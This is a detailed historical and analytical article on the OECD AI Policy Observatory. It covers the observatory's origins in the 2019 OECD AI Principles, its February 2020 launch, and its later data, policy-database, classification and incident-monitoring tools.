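# The launch of the OECD AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI), February 2020

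## From shared principles to a plan for an observatory, 2016–2019

The OECD AI Policy Observatory, or OECD.AI, is a public website of policies, data and analysis on artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched it in Paris on 27 February 2020 to help governments put the OECD AI Principles into practice. The Principles are a non-binding standard that 42 countries had signed up to nine months earlier. Much of the case for the observatory is based on what those countries agreed in the Principles and how much they left undecided.

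The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. In 2019 it had 36 members, mostly high-income market democracies. Members use it to compare their policies and occasionally to agree common standards.

### What an OECD Recommendation does

Every member government has a seat on the OECD's governing body, the Council. The Council can adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on members, and Recommendations, which are not. The AI Principles are a Recommendation. According to the explanatory notes in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Recommendations carry "great moral force" in practice, and governments are expected to do their utmost to implement them fully. Members that don't intend to do so usually abstain when the Council adopts a Recommendation, although no rule requires this. Governments outside the OECD can also formally accept a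 Recommendation, and the OECD calls any government that has done so, member or not, an Adherent.

The AI Principles are not legally binding, so it is fair to ask whether they change anything. When the OECD (2019) announced them, it cited its Principles of Corporate Governance and its Privacy Guidelines as precedents for such influence. The Privacy Guidelines are the closer precedent because they also began with worries about a new use of computers.

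The Council adopted the Privacy Guidelines on 23 September 1980, after an expert group led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby drafted them. Several countries had passed data laws during the 1970s, and OECD members feared that conflicting rules would obstruct the flow of information across borders. The Guidelines gave members eight short common principles. Under these principles, for example, organisations should limit the personal data they collect, and individuals should be able to see the data held about them and have errors corrected.

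Australia offers the clearest evidence of the Guidelines' influence. The preamble of its Privacy Act of 1988 cites the OECD Council's recommendation, and the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Development of current Australian privacy principles* treats the Guidelines as the foundation of the Act's principles. A 2011 OECD review describes similar influence in other countries. New Zealand's Act of 1993 elaborates on the OECD principles about collecting data, and Japan's law of 2003 incorporates the OECD principles. In Canada, a committee of business, government, union and civil-society representatives used the Guidelines as the starting point for a model code, which the legislature then wrote into a statute that came into force in 2001.

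The same review also shows the limits of the Guidelines' influence. More than a third of the OECD's 24 members already had privacy laws by 1980, so the Guidelines cannot explain those. Their effect on the European Union's data protection directive, which was binding and itself shaped laws well beyond Europe, is "less clear", according to the review. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) now carries a note that every Adherent answering a 2021 questionnaire had privacy legislation, but by then the European rules had also been encouraging such laws for a quarter of a century. The precedent seems to hold best for countries that had no law yet and wanted a template, though even they were slow to legislate. Australia took eight years, Canada about twenty and Mexico thirty.

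### From a half-day forum to 42 countries

The OECD's work on AI policy started small, with a half-day forum in Paris on 17 November 2016, described in the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017). The OECD had run these forums since 2005 to look ahead at technical developments that might matter for the internet economy, and earlier topics included cloud computing and big data. The OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016) explains the choice of AI by pointing out that AI already underpinned more than half of global financial transactions, and that earlier that year an AI program had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go.

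The conference "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" followed in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017. According to the OECD's summary, speakers broadly agreed that the speed of AI's development called for national and international policy frameworks.

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, through which member governments run the organisation's digital work, agreed to set up an expert group to work out what such principles might contain. Its more than 50 members came from about 20 governments, business, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. The group met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai that February. The committee turned the group's output into a draft Recommendation and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. This was quick compared with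 the Privacy Guidelines, which took three years from a preparatory symposium to adoption.

Ministers adopted the text at the OECD's annual Council meeting in Paris on 22 May 2019. All 36 members signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) noted that the signatories included the United States but not China. Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, which belong to the European Union but not to the OECD, did not sign either, although the European Commission backed the Principles. The OECD describes the text as the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

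The 2019 text, which the OECD revised in 2024, has two halves. The first holds five principles for everyone who plays an active part in building or running AI systems:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet.
2. Human-centred values and fairness: AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as the possibility of a human decision.
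3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and should be able to understand and challenge its results.
4. Robustness, security and safety: AI systems should work properly throughout their lives, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and those responsible should keep managing the risks.
5. Accountability: the organisations and individuals behind an AI system should answer for its proper functioning.

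The second half is for governments alone. In it the Council recommends that they:

1. invest in AI research and development, and encourage private investment;
2. foster the digital infrastructure that AI needs, along with ways of sharing data and knowledge;
3. shape rules and policies that help trustworthy AI move from the laboratory into use, including through controlled trials;
4. build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market, with support for workers who lose their jobs;
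5. co-operate across borders on trustworthy AI, including on technical standards and comparable measurements.

### What the G20 took up

Within six weeks, the G20 also took up the text. Japan chaired the group, which consisted of nineteen large economies and the European Union, in 2019. Accounts of this step often conflate two separate meetings.

The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met first, in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June, and attached an annex titled "G20 AI Principles" to their statement (G20, 2019). The annex reproduces both halves of the OECD text almost word for word. In its opening sentence, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic usage means that it acknowledges them without endorsing them.

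The G20 leaders met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June. In their declaration (G20, 2019), they committed themselves to a human-centred approach to AI and said that they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles", which they described as drawn from the OECD Recommendation. They did not restate the principles, and the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) observed in its assessment of the summit that the declaration "does not go into the specifics". The OECD has since written that the leaders "endorsed" the G20 AI Principles. That is a reasonable description for the five principles but too strong for the five recommendations, because the ministers had only taken note of the recommendations and the leaders said nothing further about them.

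Even so, the G20 won the principles much wider support than the OECD could have alone. Its members include China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had adhered to the OECD Recommendation in 2019. *OECD leads push for international ethics of AI standards* (Flood, 2019) reported at the end of May that China had not signed, despite its heavy investment in AI. A month later, the Chinese government joined the other G20 members in welcoming the same five principles under another name. It could do so as a full member of the G20, without accepting an instrument of the OECD, to which it did not belong. G20 leaders reaffirmed the principles in a declaration in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025).

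The G20's support was of limited use to the future observatory. The website was to collect and compare what governments do, which is the subject of the five recommendations, but the G20 members that had not signed the OECD text had not committed to those recommendations. The ministers at Tsukuba also did not mention the OECD's planned website when they discussed sharing information on AI. They named the G20's own Repository of Digital Policies, which Argentina had set up during its presidency the year before, and "other open and collaborative efforts".

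### The plan for an observatory

The 2019 Principles set out what governments should aim for, but their recommendations gave ministries little guidance on how to achieve it. Governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research, but the text doesn't indicate a sensible amount or the kind of programme that has worked elsewhere. Governments should also review their regulations "as appropriate". This loose wording probably made it easier for 42 governments to sign the same text, but it also meant that very different policies, or very little policy at all, could pass for compliance.

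At the end of the Recommendation, the Council instructed the digital committee to develop practical guidance, with a progress report due by the end of December 2019, and to provide a forum for governments to exchange information and experience. It also told the committee to monitor how Adherents carried out the Recommendation and to report back within five years. The fifth recommendation to governments called for internationally comparable metrics and for evidence to assess progress. In the background notes to the Recommendation, the OECD said the guidance and the exchange of information would happen "largely through the OECD AI Policy Observatory". The observatory's core would be a live database of national strategies, policies and initiatives, which countries could update themselves and compare.

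The OECD was already planning the observatory before the Principles were adopted in May 2019. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a set of slides for a network of parliamentarians, listed a policy observatory on "AI in Society" as ongoing work on 10 October 2018. The expert group had met only once by then, and the possible Council Recommendation appeared in the same list with a question mark after it. The adoption of the Principles gave the planned observatory, a shared base of evidence on AI policy, a definite purpose.

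The United States government saw the job in those terms. Adam Murray, a State Department official who represented the country at the OECD, told an audience on 25 July 2019 that "going forward our focus is on implementation" and that the observatory should help, MeriTalk reported. Murray expected it to open later that year, and the OECD's own notes to the Recommendation also gave late 2019 as the launch date. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence for Science, Industry and Society (AISIS)* (2019), a programme note for a policy session in Mexico City on 23 October, moved the launch to "early 2020" without giving a reason. The observatory opened on 27 February 2020.

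The observatory's official aim, as set out in the OECD brochure *A platform to share and shape AI policies*, is to help countries "enable, nurture and monitor" the responsible development of trustworthy AI for the benefit of society. The OECD proposed to do this partly by collecting and sharing evidence, where it could draw on its long experience of making national statistics comparable. It also meant to work across policy fields, because AI raises questions for ministries of health, education, employment and transport as well as those in charge of digital affairs. The OECD has committees or specialists for nearly all of these fields. The observatory would be based in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, but the whole organisation was to contribute.

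The remaining element of the plan was partnership with companies, universities, civil society, technical bodies and other international organisations. The expert group that prepared the Principles had worked in the same way, and its larger successor, the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), would hold its first meeting at the launch.

Of the three verbs, "monitor" describes the most ambitious task. A website can publish examples and guidance for any interested government, but monitoring requires information from governments that may have little to report. The Council had left the formal duty to monitor with the digital committee. The observatory's role was to supply the evidence, much of which the governments concerned entered themselves. The Council's instructions did not give the OECD the power to require governments to submit entries.

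## The launch in Paris, 26–27 February 2020

The observatory opened towards the end of a two-day meeting at the OECD's headquarters, the first for its new network of experts, ONE AI. The OECD (2020) later published the fullest account of both days, an overview and agenda with the programme, the speakers and a selection of their remarks. The organisers chose the remarks, and none criticises the observatory, so the document is better evidence of who took part and what they hoped for than of how far they disagreed.

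### The network of experts

The OECD's digital committee had decided in July 2019 to set up ONE AI to advise on good practice in carrying out the Principles. Thirty countries and the European Commission sent representatives. So did the four outside groups with a standing role in the committee's work, which represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. Several international organisations also joined, including the Council of Europe, the World Bank and UNESCO. OECD staff then invited more experts to broaden the membership.

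The OECD's booklet of biographies for the meeting lists about 60 members. Adam Murray, the State Department official who had spoken about implementation the previous July, chaired the network. The members included people from IBM, Microsoft, Intel, Google and Facebook, and from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, as well as academics, union officials and privacy campaigners. Brazil and Singapore, which are not OECD members, each had an official on the list. Nobody on it worked for a Chinese, Indian or Russian institution, although all three governments had welcomed the G20's version of the five principles eight months earlier.

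### Before the launch

On the first day the experts had lunch with a group of parliamentarians who followed AI. Cédric O, France's digital minister, gave the keynote on French priorities for international co-operation. The organisers wanted the experts to tell lawmakers which issues mattered most and, "if appropriate", where not to intervene. IBM's Barry O'Brien and Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, were due to respond, but the OECD did not publish their answers. According to Emerj, an AI research firm whose head, Daniel Faggella, attended both days and interviewed O, the minister spoke of a tension between regulation and innovation in Europe and of the need for democratic countries to balance the two.

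The working session that followed was about how to make AI trustworthy in practice. Lynne Parker, deputy chief technology officer at the White House, outlined the possible mix of policies. Eric Badique, the European Commission's adviser on AI, presented the White Paper that the European Commission (2020) had published a week earlier, on 19 February. The White Paper proposed a European framework for AI based on "excellence and trust".

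The experts then split into three groups to hear eighteen presentations. One group discussed codes of conduct, including Singapore's model framework for companies and guidelines backed by privacy advocates. Another discussed technical approaches such as standards and certification, and the third covered work by governments and international bodies.

In the technical group, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, described how the company had handled GPT-2, a language model that could write long passages of text from any prompt. OpenAI had released it in stages over nine months of 2019, rather than all at once, as was usual. Its researchers feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and phishing, according to a study by Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, summarised in barnoldlaw's *Operationalising AI ethics*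 (2020). Clark also spoke about model cards, short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it performs.

GPT-2 was a good test of the OECD's fourth principle, which covers safety and foreseeable misuse. OpenAI had tried to deal with misuse before full release, and other researchers disagreed about whether its approach was right. VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice* reported that some called the staged release a publicity stunt or a betrayal of peer review. Newman credited OpenAI with encouraging developers to think about the ethics of releasing a model.

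The second day began with the problem of how to classify AI. A country's share of AI research or AI jobs depends on how statisticians define AI, and their definitions differed. Jonathan Frankle and Taylor Reynolds of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened with examples of how hard AI is to define. Kuansan Wang of Microsoft then explained how an algorithm could identify types of AI automatically by sorting research papers into clusters. Kathleen Walch of the analyst firm Cognilytica divided AI into seven patterns of use. OECD analysts had meanwhile been reviewing national surveys of firms that adopt AI. These methods count papers, uses and firms, so a country could look strong on one measure and weak on another.

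The OECD hoped for broad agreement by late 2020 on a consistent way to quantify AI. Clark later co-chaired the OECD's working group on classifying AI systems, according to CNAS's *Jack Clark*.

### The launch programme

Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, introduced the observatory. Gabriela Ramos, the OECD's chief of staff and its lead negotiator at the G20, formally opened it and called it "an important step towards bringing the OECD AI principles to life". Audrey Plonk, head of the digital economy division, and Karine Perset, who ran the observatory, then took the audience through the website. It had four parts, or "pillars": the Principles, policy areas such as jobs and health, trends and data, and the policies of individual countries.

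The OECD's record does not list Angel Gurría, its secretary-general at the time, as a speaker, although some press coverage could suggest that he spoke. TechHQ's *OECD policies will tackle AI 'anxieties'* quoted several sentences from Gurría in its report on the launch, including the remark about "anxieties and ethical concerns" used in its headline. The same sentences appear almost word for word in the OECD's (2019) press release announcing the Principles in May 2019, nine months before the launch.

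Five panels followed the demonstration.

| Panel | Speakers and their posts at the time |
|---|---|
| Governments, on the site's role in national policy | Makiko Yamada, vice-minister at Japan's communications ministry; Lynne Parker, White House; Michael Schoenstein, head of strategic foresight at the German labour ministry's policy lab; Eric Badique, European Commission |
| Partners already providing data or tools | Marko Grobelnik, Jožef Stefan Institute, Slovenia; Kuansan Wang and Carolyn Nguyen, Microsoft; Igor Perisic, chief data officer of LinkedIn |
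| Prospective contributors, on the next phase | Jack Clark, OpenAI; Taylor Reynolds, MIT; Michael Sellitto, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI; Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of The Future Society; David Sadek, vice-president for research at Thales |
| Governments, international bodies and parliamentarians, on co-operation | Samuel Marleau Ouellet, Canadian industry ministry; Yoichi Iida, chair of the OECD's digital committee; Sasha Rubel, programme specialist at UNESCO; Aki Enkenberg, World Bank; Alessandro Fusacchia, founder of an Italian inter-parliamentary group on AI |
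| Stakeholder groups, with Ulrik Knudsen, OECD deputy secretary-general | Clara Neppel, engineers' association IEEE; Russell Mills, Business at OECD; Pierre Habbard, Trade Union Advisory Committee; Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) |

### What the speakers wanted from it

Yamada had led the organisation of the April 2016 G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu, Japan, where, according to the OECD's booklet, international discussion of AI guidelines began. Yamada's request was the most practical. Yamada said that officials discussing a policy need to cite what other countries have done, and that a website where they could look this up "exactly matches the needs of policymakers". Plonk gave a similar example in an interview with VentureBeat the following week, saying that a small country drafting a national AI strategy could use the site to see what others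 had done and compare itself with its peers.

Schoenstein wanted agreement on "what we mean when we talk about AI". Without it, he argued, governments would not know what they were measuring and could not tell whether their policies worked. Such agreement is much harder to provide than what Yamada asked for. A well-kept catalogue can show that Japan and Germany both have an AI strategy, but a government that wants to know which strategy did more good needs common definitions and some measure of results. Germany had committed resources to this work. It was leading the observatory's programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills, TechHQ reported, and one of its four themes was how to identify and classify AI systems. Schoenstein's policy lab was to do the German research.

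The companies and institutes that supplied the data praised the site. Nguyen said it could help governments move "from principles to practice", and Grobelnik described how it used AI to process streams of data from around the world. The European Commission announced on the same day that it was joining the OECD in monitoring AI globally, because policymakers were struggling to keep up with the technology. Neppel said the site could also help engineers who build AI systems or write standards for them to understand the policies that affected their work.

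Sellitto thought there were too many initiatives and hoped the OECD would become "some kind of a centre of gravity" for them. The previous day's eighteen presentations support his view. The Council of Europe had a committee on AI, UNESCO was preparing an international standard, two engineering standards bodies had their own programmes, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, was organising a separate world congress in Prague for that April. The OECD later used Sellitto's phrase as a heading in a write-up, which also mentioned a request to host the secretariat of a new international partnership on AI. But the OECD could become the centre only if the other organisations accepted it in that role, and several had their own mandates and members.

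Rubel proposed dividing the work between the OECD and UNESCO. The OECD would give "upstream policy advice" on economic and technical practice. UNESCO would go deeper into education, science, culture and the media, and would bring in the concerns of the global south and questions of gender equality. The proposal was diplomatically sensible, but the two organisations' work already overlapped. The OECD Principles cover human rights and fairness as well as economics, and the OECD planned to follow education policy through the observatory too. UNESCO's planned standard, which Rubel had presented the day before, would be a second international text on many of the same questions.

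Technology companies had a commercial reason to want more co-ordination. The CCIA (2020), a technology trade association, welcomed the observatory on launch day, and Christian Borggreen, who ran its Brussels office, said global co-operation on AI governance was critical. In *OECD Launches AI Policy Observatory*, a post on its Disruptive Competition Project blog, the association argued that regulators who rush to set rules separately may create conflicting standards, protectionist certification schemes and other barriers to trade. The association did not accuse any particular regulator, but the Commission had published its White Paper eight days earlier.

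It is harder to tell what labour wanted, because the OECD's record names Habbard, who spoke for the trade unions on the last panel, but includes none of his remarks. The same is true of Mills, who spoke for business.

### A members' club with a public website

Parker saw the OECD's limited membership as an advantage. In a Politico interview quoted by the Disruptive Competition Project, Parker called the organisation "a group of like-minded democratic nations, who share our values" and said they understood the importance of innovation. Knudsen, however, closed the launch by saying, "This is not OECD-centred," and promising that the observatory would also serve non-members and "reach out to the rest of the world".

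The two positions are compatible if the members agree on the standards and everyone can use the information. Plonk described the site in roughly this way, as "a completely open platform" that already drew on a survey of both members and non-members. Its data also supported Knudsen's case for breadth. On launch day, the consultancy Oliver Wyman used the site for Oliver Wyman Forum's *China and Big Tech Are the New Powers in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which reported that China now published more AI research papers than the United States or the European Union. An observatory that covered only like-minded democracies would have missed the largest producer of research. Even so, the consultancy described the site as a tool for the OECD's own members.

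Rotenberg also valued the OECD as a group of democracies, but he was reminding members of their commitments, while Parker was telling outsiders what the members had in common. Rotenberg said the OECD had "a unique commitment to economic growth and to democratic values", and according to EPIC (2020) he urged its members to defend the rule of law, fundamental rights and democratic institutions. He also warned that automated decisions would have profound effects on employment, education and criminal justice.

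Faggella thought the smaller membership made for franker discussion. In his experience, speakers at the United Nations had to be careful about human rights and democracy because some member states were unlikely to accept the usual definitions, while at the OECD they could discuss both openly. But governments outside the OECD have less reason to regard the results as theirs. The launch did little to change that, and Knudsen's promise of outreach was mostly a plan for later. Every national government on the panels belonged to the OECD, and the officials from UNESCO and the World Bank came closest to representing other countries.

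### The mood, and how far the talk of risk went

Plonk had joined the OECD in 2019 after more than a decade at the chipmaker Intel. Asked why the OECD had built the observatory, Plonk said of the Principles, "We could just put them on the shelf and walk away." The OECD preferred to give its data to people who could use it. Plonk described the mood in Paris as positive and told VentureBeat, "You don't hear anyone saying we should shut this down." Participants saw an opportunity and some risk, and believed good policy could manage the risk.

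Plonk added that policymakers did not understand the technology very well and that a lack of information made it easy to be scared. The observatory was meant to help with this. Officials who know little about AI may well fear the wrong things, but the argument depends on better information calming people, and for some risks it could alarm them more.

Faggella was more impressed by the participants, who had much more expertise in AI than he was used to at intergovernmental meetings. He found their conversations about risk "much more informed and nuanced" than those of two years earlier. Plonk was talking about policymakers in general, so both could be right. More importantly for the new website, Faggella heard no firm best practices or concrete recommendations for using AI policy to strengthen human rights, democracy or growth. If he was right, the observatory could show governments what others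 were doing but had little basis yet for advising them on which policies worked.

The programme, published quotations and press reports from the two days cover matters such as bias, privacy, jobs and the misuse of generated text. None of them mentions severe or catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI or AI causing deaths on a large scale. However, some participants had thought about more powerful systems. Clark's entry in the OECD's booklet describes OpenAI's purpose as spreading the benefits of artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Wallach had written a book about keeping technology under human control.

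This is weak evidence about what people said. Clark spoke in three sessions, including one on "AI policy challenges and opportunities", and the OECD published no quotation from any of them. CSISAC's *Going Digital* (2020), a notice from the OECD's civil-society council, announced a webcast of the launch beforehand, and Justicia's *OECD Launches its Policy Observatory* linked to a recording of the whole event. Someone may have raised catastrophic risk at the launch, but if so, the OECD did not include it among the points it publicised.

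Newman came closer to the subject that May, in the Berkeley study that also covered GPT-2. In an interview for Global Government Forum's *OECD AI policy unit can help bolster national standards, report finds* (2020), Newman warned that intense competition could lead some countries to cut corners on safety and accountability, and that the resulting distrust could contribute to the weaponisation of AI. The study presented the observatory as a possible counterweight to this "AI nationalism" because it gave governments a common source of guidance. That seems plausible for a government unsure what good policy looks like, but a database does not remove the other reasons a government might lower its standards if it believes it is in a race. Newman hoped that the principles would eventually lead to strong regulation and to international law against unacceptable uses of AI.

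## The data and policy tools, 2020–2026

All four parts of the website shown in Paris, from the Principles to the policies of individual countries, were still there in November 2026. The menu above the OECD blog post *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* listed them alongside newer tools such as an incident tracker and a set of country scores.

### Data from partners

The OECD relied on partners for much of the trends section. LinkedIn provided data on AI skills, Microsoft provided research publications from Microsoft Academic Graph, and the news-monitoring platform Event Registry provided news. This gave the observatory a lot of data quickly, but each source had gaps. LinkedIn's figures, for example, cover only people with a LinkedIn profile, and membership rates vary by country. One skills chart at launch put many European countries behind India, China and the United States,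 according to *European Commission and OECD join forces to monitor development of AI*, a notice from CEPIS, a federation of European computing societies. A minister would have needed to know how the OECD had measured skills before acting on the chart.

The observatory lost a data source when its partner Microsoft retired its academic database at the end of 2021. The OECD moved to OpenAlex, an open catalogue of more than 245 million publications. The OECD's methods note, *OpenAlex*, explains how the observatory uses the catalogue to compare countries. The observatory counts a paper as AI research only if OpenAlex has tagged it with artificial intelligence or machine learning. This leaves out papers on computer vision or speech recognition that have neither tag, so the totals are probably too low.

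Many papers have authors in several countries, so the observatory offers a fractional count as well as a raw one. In the fractional count, a paper with four authors at American institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French institution adds four-sixths to the US total and one-sixth to each of the others. OpenAlex has the authors' institutions for only about 51% of AI publications, and if the gaps affect some countries more than others, the comparison between them will be wrong.

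The measure of quality is much rougher. The OECD divides a paper's citations by the number of years between its publication and the coming year, and calls any result above 0.946 high quality. A paper from 2020 with six citations in 2025 scores 1 and so counts as high quality. The charts also show a drop in OpenAlex's data in 2024. In a note, the OECD attributes this mostly to one-off changes in data processing and availability, but a reader who missed the note could easily conclude that research had slowed.

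The site matches news articles to principles and policy areas by keyword and labels each article positive, neutral or negative. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, a word-based tool called VADER scores the first five sentences of each article. VADER's developers designed it for social media. A report about AI that detects cancer early could easily be labelled negative because of its vocabulary, so the sentiment charts are a weak guide to how the press views AI.

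### The policy database

At the launch, Makiko Yamada of Japan's communications ministry had asked for a place to look up what other countries had done. The policy database came closest to providing one. The OECD built the database with the European Commission, which had run its own monitoring service, AI Watch, since December 2018. Both followed many of the same governments, and the Commission said they would keep their information "harmonized, consistent and up-to-date".

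The database opened with more than 300 policies and strategies from nearly 60 countries. A year later, Galindo, Perset and Sheeka (2021), in *An overview of national AI strategies and policies*, counted more than 620 from over 60 countries and the European Union. By March 2025, the database's web page, *National AI policies & strategies* (OECD, 2021), reported over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU. The average therefore rose from about five initiatives per country to about fourteen. Governments adopted many new policies in those years, but the total doubled in the first year alone, which suggests that the OECD and its contributors were also adding older ones.

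Users can browse the entries by country, target group and policy instrument (the type of action, such as a grant or a regulation). The OECD's *AI in France*, for example, lists a national plan for AI training, which aims to create internationally renowned centres and spread AI teaching throughout higher education. Charts below the policies cover French research, software, skills and venture capital, and each links to the same chart for all countries.

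The plan's description begins "An ambitions massively funded national training plan on AI". The spelling error and the enthusiasm about the funding both suggest that someone close to the policy wrote the text and that nobody edited it much. This follows from the OECD's original plan to have countries update their own records. Governments know their policies best, but they have reason to describe them favorably.

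An official in another country could learn from this entry that France had such a plan and whom it was for, but not whether it worked. The OECD has looked at implementation separately in its country studies, including *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, whose first volume has a chapter on France. The chapter describes a French skills programme that aims to train 400,000 people a year by 2030. That figure is a target, so a government would still want to know how many people finished the training and what they did afterwards.

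Another problem with counting initiatives is that a binding law and an advisory committee each count as one. A government that splits its strategy into ten programmes will seem busier than one that puts the same money into a single fund. The obvious correction would be to compare spending, but Galindo and colleagues reported that no comprehensive method yet existed for comparing public spending on AI research across countries.

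The database is better at showing what governments choose to work on and how they organise that work. Galindo and colleagues used it to compare the priorities of 21 countries, and found that all 21 prioritised health care while only three chose finance. They also described who runs AI policy. France co-ordinated it from the prime minister's office, while the United States gave oversight to the White House science office and set up a National AI Initiative Office.

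Outside researchers have analysed the records. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, used them to check whether governments' stated goals matched their policy instruments. They found that the more coherent strategies tied economic competitiveness closely to innovation funding, and that ethical goals often lacked matching regulation. The finding is plausible, but they give their sample as "15-20" strategies, which is oddly vague for such a small study. Their method also tests only whether a plan is coherent on paper, not whether governments carried it out.

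### A common way to describe AI systems

Michael Schoenstein of the German labour ministry had wanted governments to agree on what they meant by AI. The experts' session in Paris on classification led to the OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems, published in February 2022. The framework describes an AI system along five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output.

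For a system that a bank uses to score loan applicants, an official would note under "people and planet" who the system affects, whether applicants can opt out, and which rights are at stake, such as protection from discrimination. The economic context is consumer finance. The data might be income and repayment records, which are personal and may reflect past bias. The model could be a statistical one trained on earlier loans. The system's task is to forecast who will repay, and the official would record whether a member of staff or the system alone makes the final decision.

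Much of the risk in this example comes from the setting. The same kind of model could recommend films, where a mistake would do little harm. That makes the framework useful to regulators who want to treat uses differently. It works less well for general-purpose models, such as those behind today's chatbots, because one model can give medical advice, write software and screen job applicants. An official would have to classify each use separately, and might not know about all of them.

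### How AIM turns news into incidents

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) began as a test version in late 2023. In a post introducing it, the OECD said the monitor would give policymakers evidence on real risks and help prepare for a common way of reporting incidents. Its filters follow the classification framework where possible.

AIM's early classifier worked on single sentences. It looked for pairs of names, such as a company and its product, and judged whether the sentence described an AI incident involving both. One of the OECD's examples describes a Tesla on Autopilot that crashed into a parked car and killed a 22-year-old. In tests, about 89% of the sentences it flagged did describe incidents, and it found about 90% of the incidents.

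Those scores probably overstate how well the classifier did on real news. The test set contained 245 incidents and only 94 other sentences, whereas incidents are rare in the daily news. The figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the 94, although the developers had picked hard cases that resembled incidents. It also described incidents poorly, scoring only 57% on the type of harm.

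In May 2024 the OECD published formal definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as engineers discovering a fault that could make a self-driving car kill a pedestrian.

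AIM changed its method in November 2024 and now uses language models built by OpenAI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process, which runs every day:

1. Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events with AI-related tags, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, which come to about 1,000 a day.
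2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, using a summary of each event. A larger model, GPT-4o, then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The same two models label each article from its full text, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, AIM relabels the event as a hazard.
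4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the severity and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, and AIM favours outlets that rank highly in their own countries.
5. AIM finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, AIM creates a new entry.

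The article vote is a sensible safeguard, because a short summary can easily leave out whether anyone was harmed. The process works less well for long stories, because AIM collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A fatal crash could therefore be listed once when it happens and again when the case reaches court.

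The OECD says in one place that AIM finds around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it finds an average of 30. Its staff are also relabelling entries from before November 2024 with the new method. Until they finish, a change in the totals around that date may be due more to the change in classification method than to AI.

### What the incident counts can show

Even the lower figure amounts to about 3,650 incidents and hazards a year, and the higher one to almost 11,000. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives 362 reported AI incidents for 2025, which it calls a record. Neither total measures how often AI causes harm, and they can differ this much without either being wrong because AIM includes hazards and gathers news automatically on a large scale.

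The OECD has mostly been clear that AIM's entries are likely to be only a subset of all incidents and hazards, and calls them a "useful starting point" for building evidence. It is working on an open process for submitting incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. The heading of its 2023 post, "AI incidents are increasing rapidly worldwide", went further than the data could support. The text below it claimed only that reports were increasing, and the post described media reports as "only the tip of the iceberg".

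The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Some themes' shares grew, some rose and fell, and others declined. A declining share doesn't mean that the problem is shrinking. If a theme accounts for 20 of 100 reports one year and 30 of 300 the next, its share falls from 20% to 10% even though it has 10 more reports.

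Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct criticism of incident counts in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, using AIM's rising monthly totals as an example. They argue that a raw count combines how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how much people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. Suppose recorded incidents double while use triples. If reporting habits stay the same, harm per use has fallen by a third, although the chart shows a steep rise. If journalists have also become twice as likely to report each incident, the true number of incidents hasn't changed, and harm per use has fallen by two-thirds.

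Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting from a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. An analyst then estimates trends in harm and in exposure separately. If both exposure and harm per use are rising, the risk is "escalating" and needs urgent attention. If exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, as in the example above, it is "mitigating", which suggests that safeguards may be working. If there is too little evidence, the analyst does not classify the risk.

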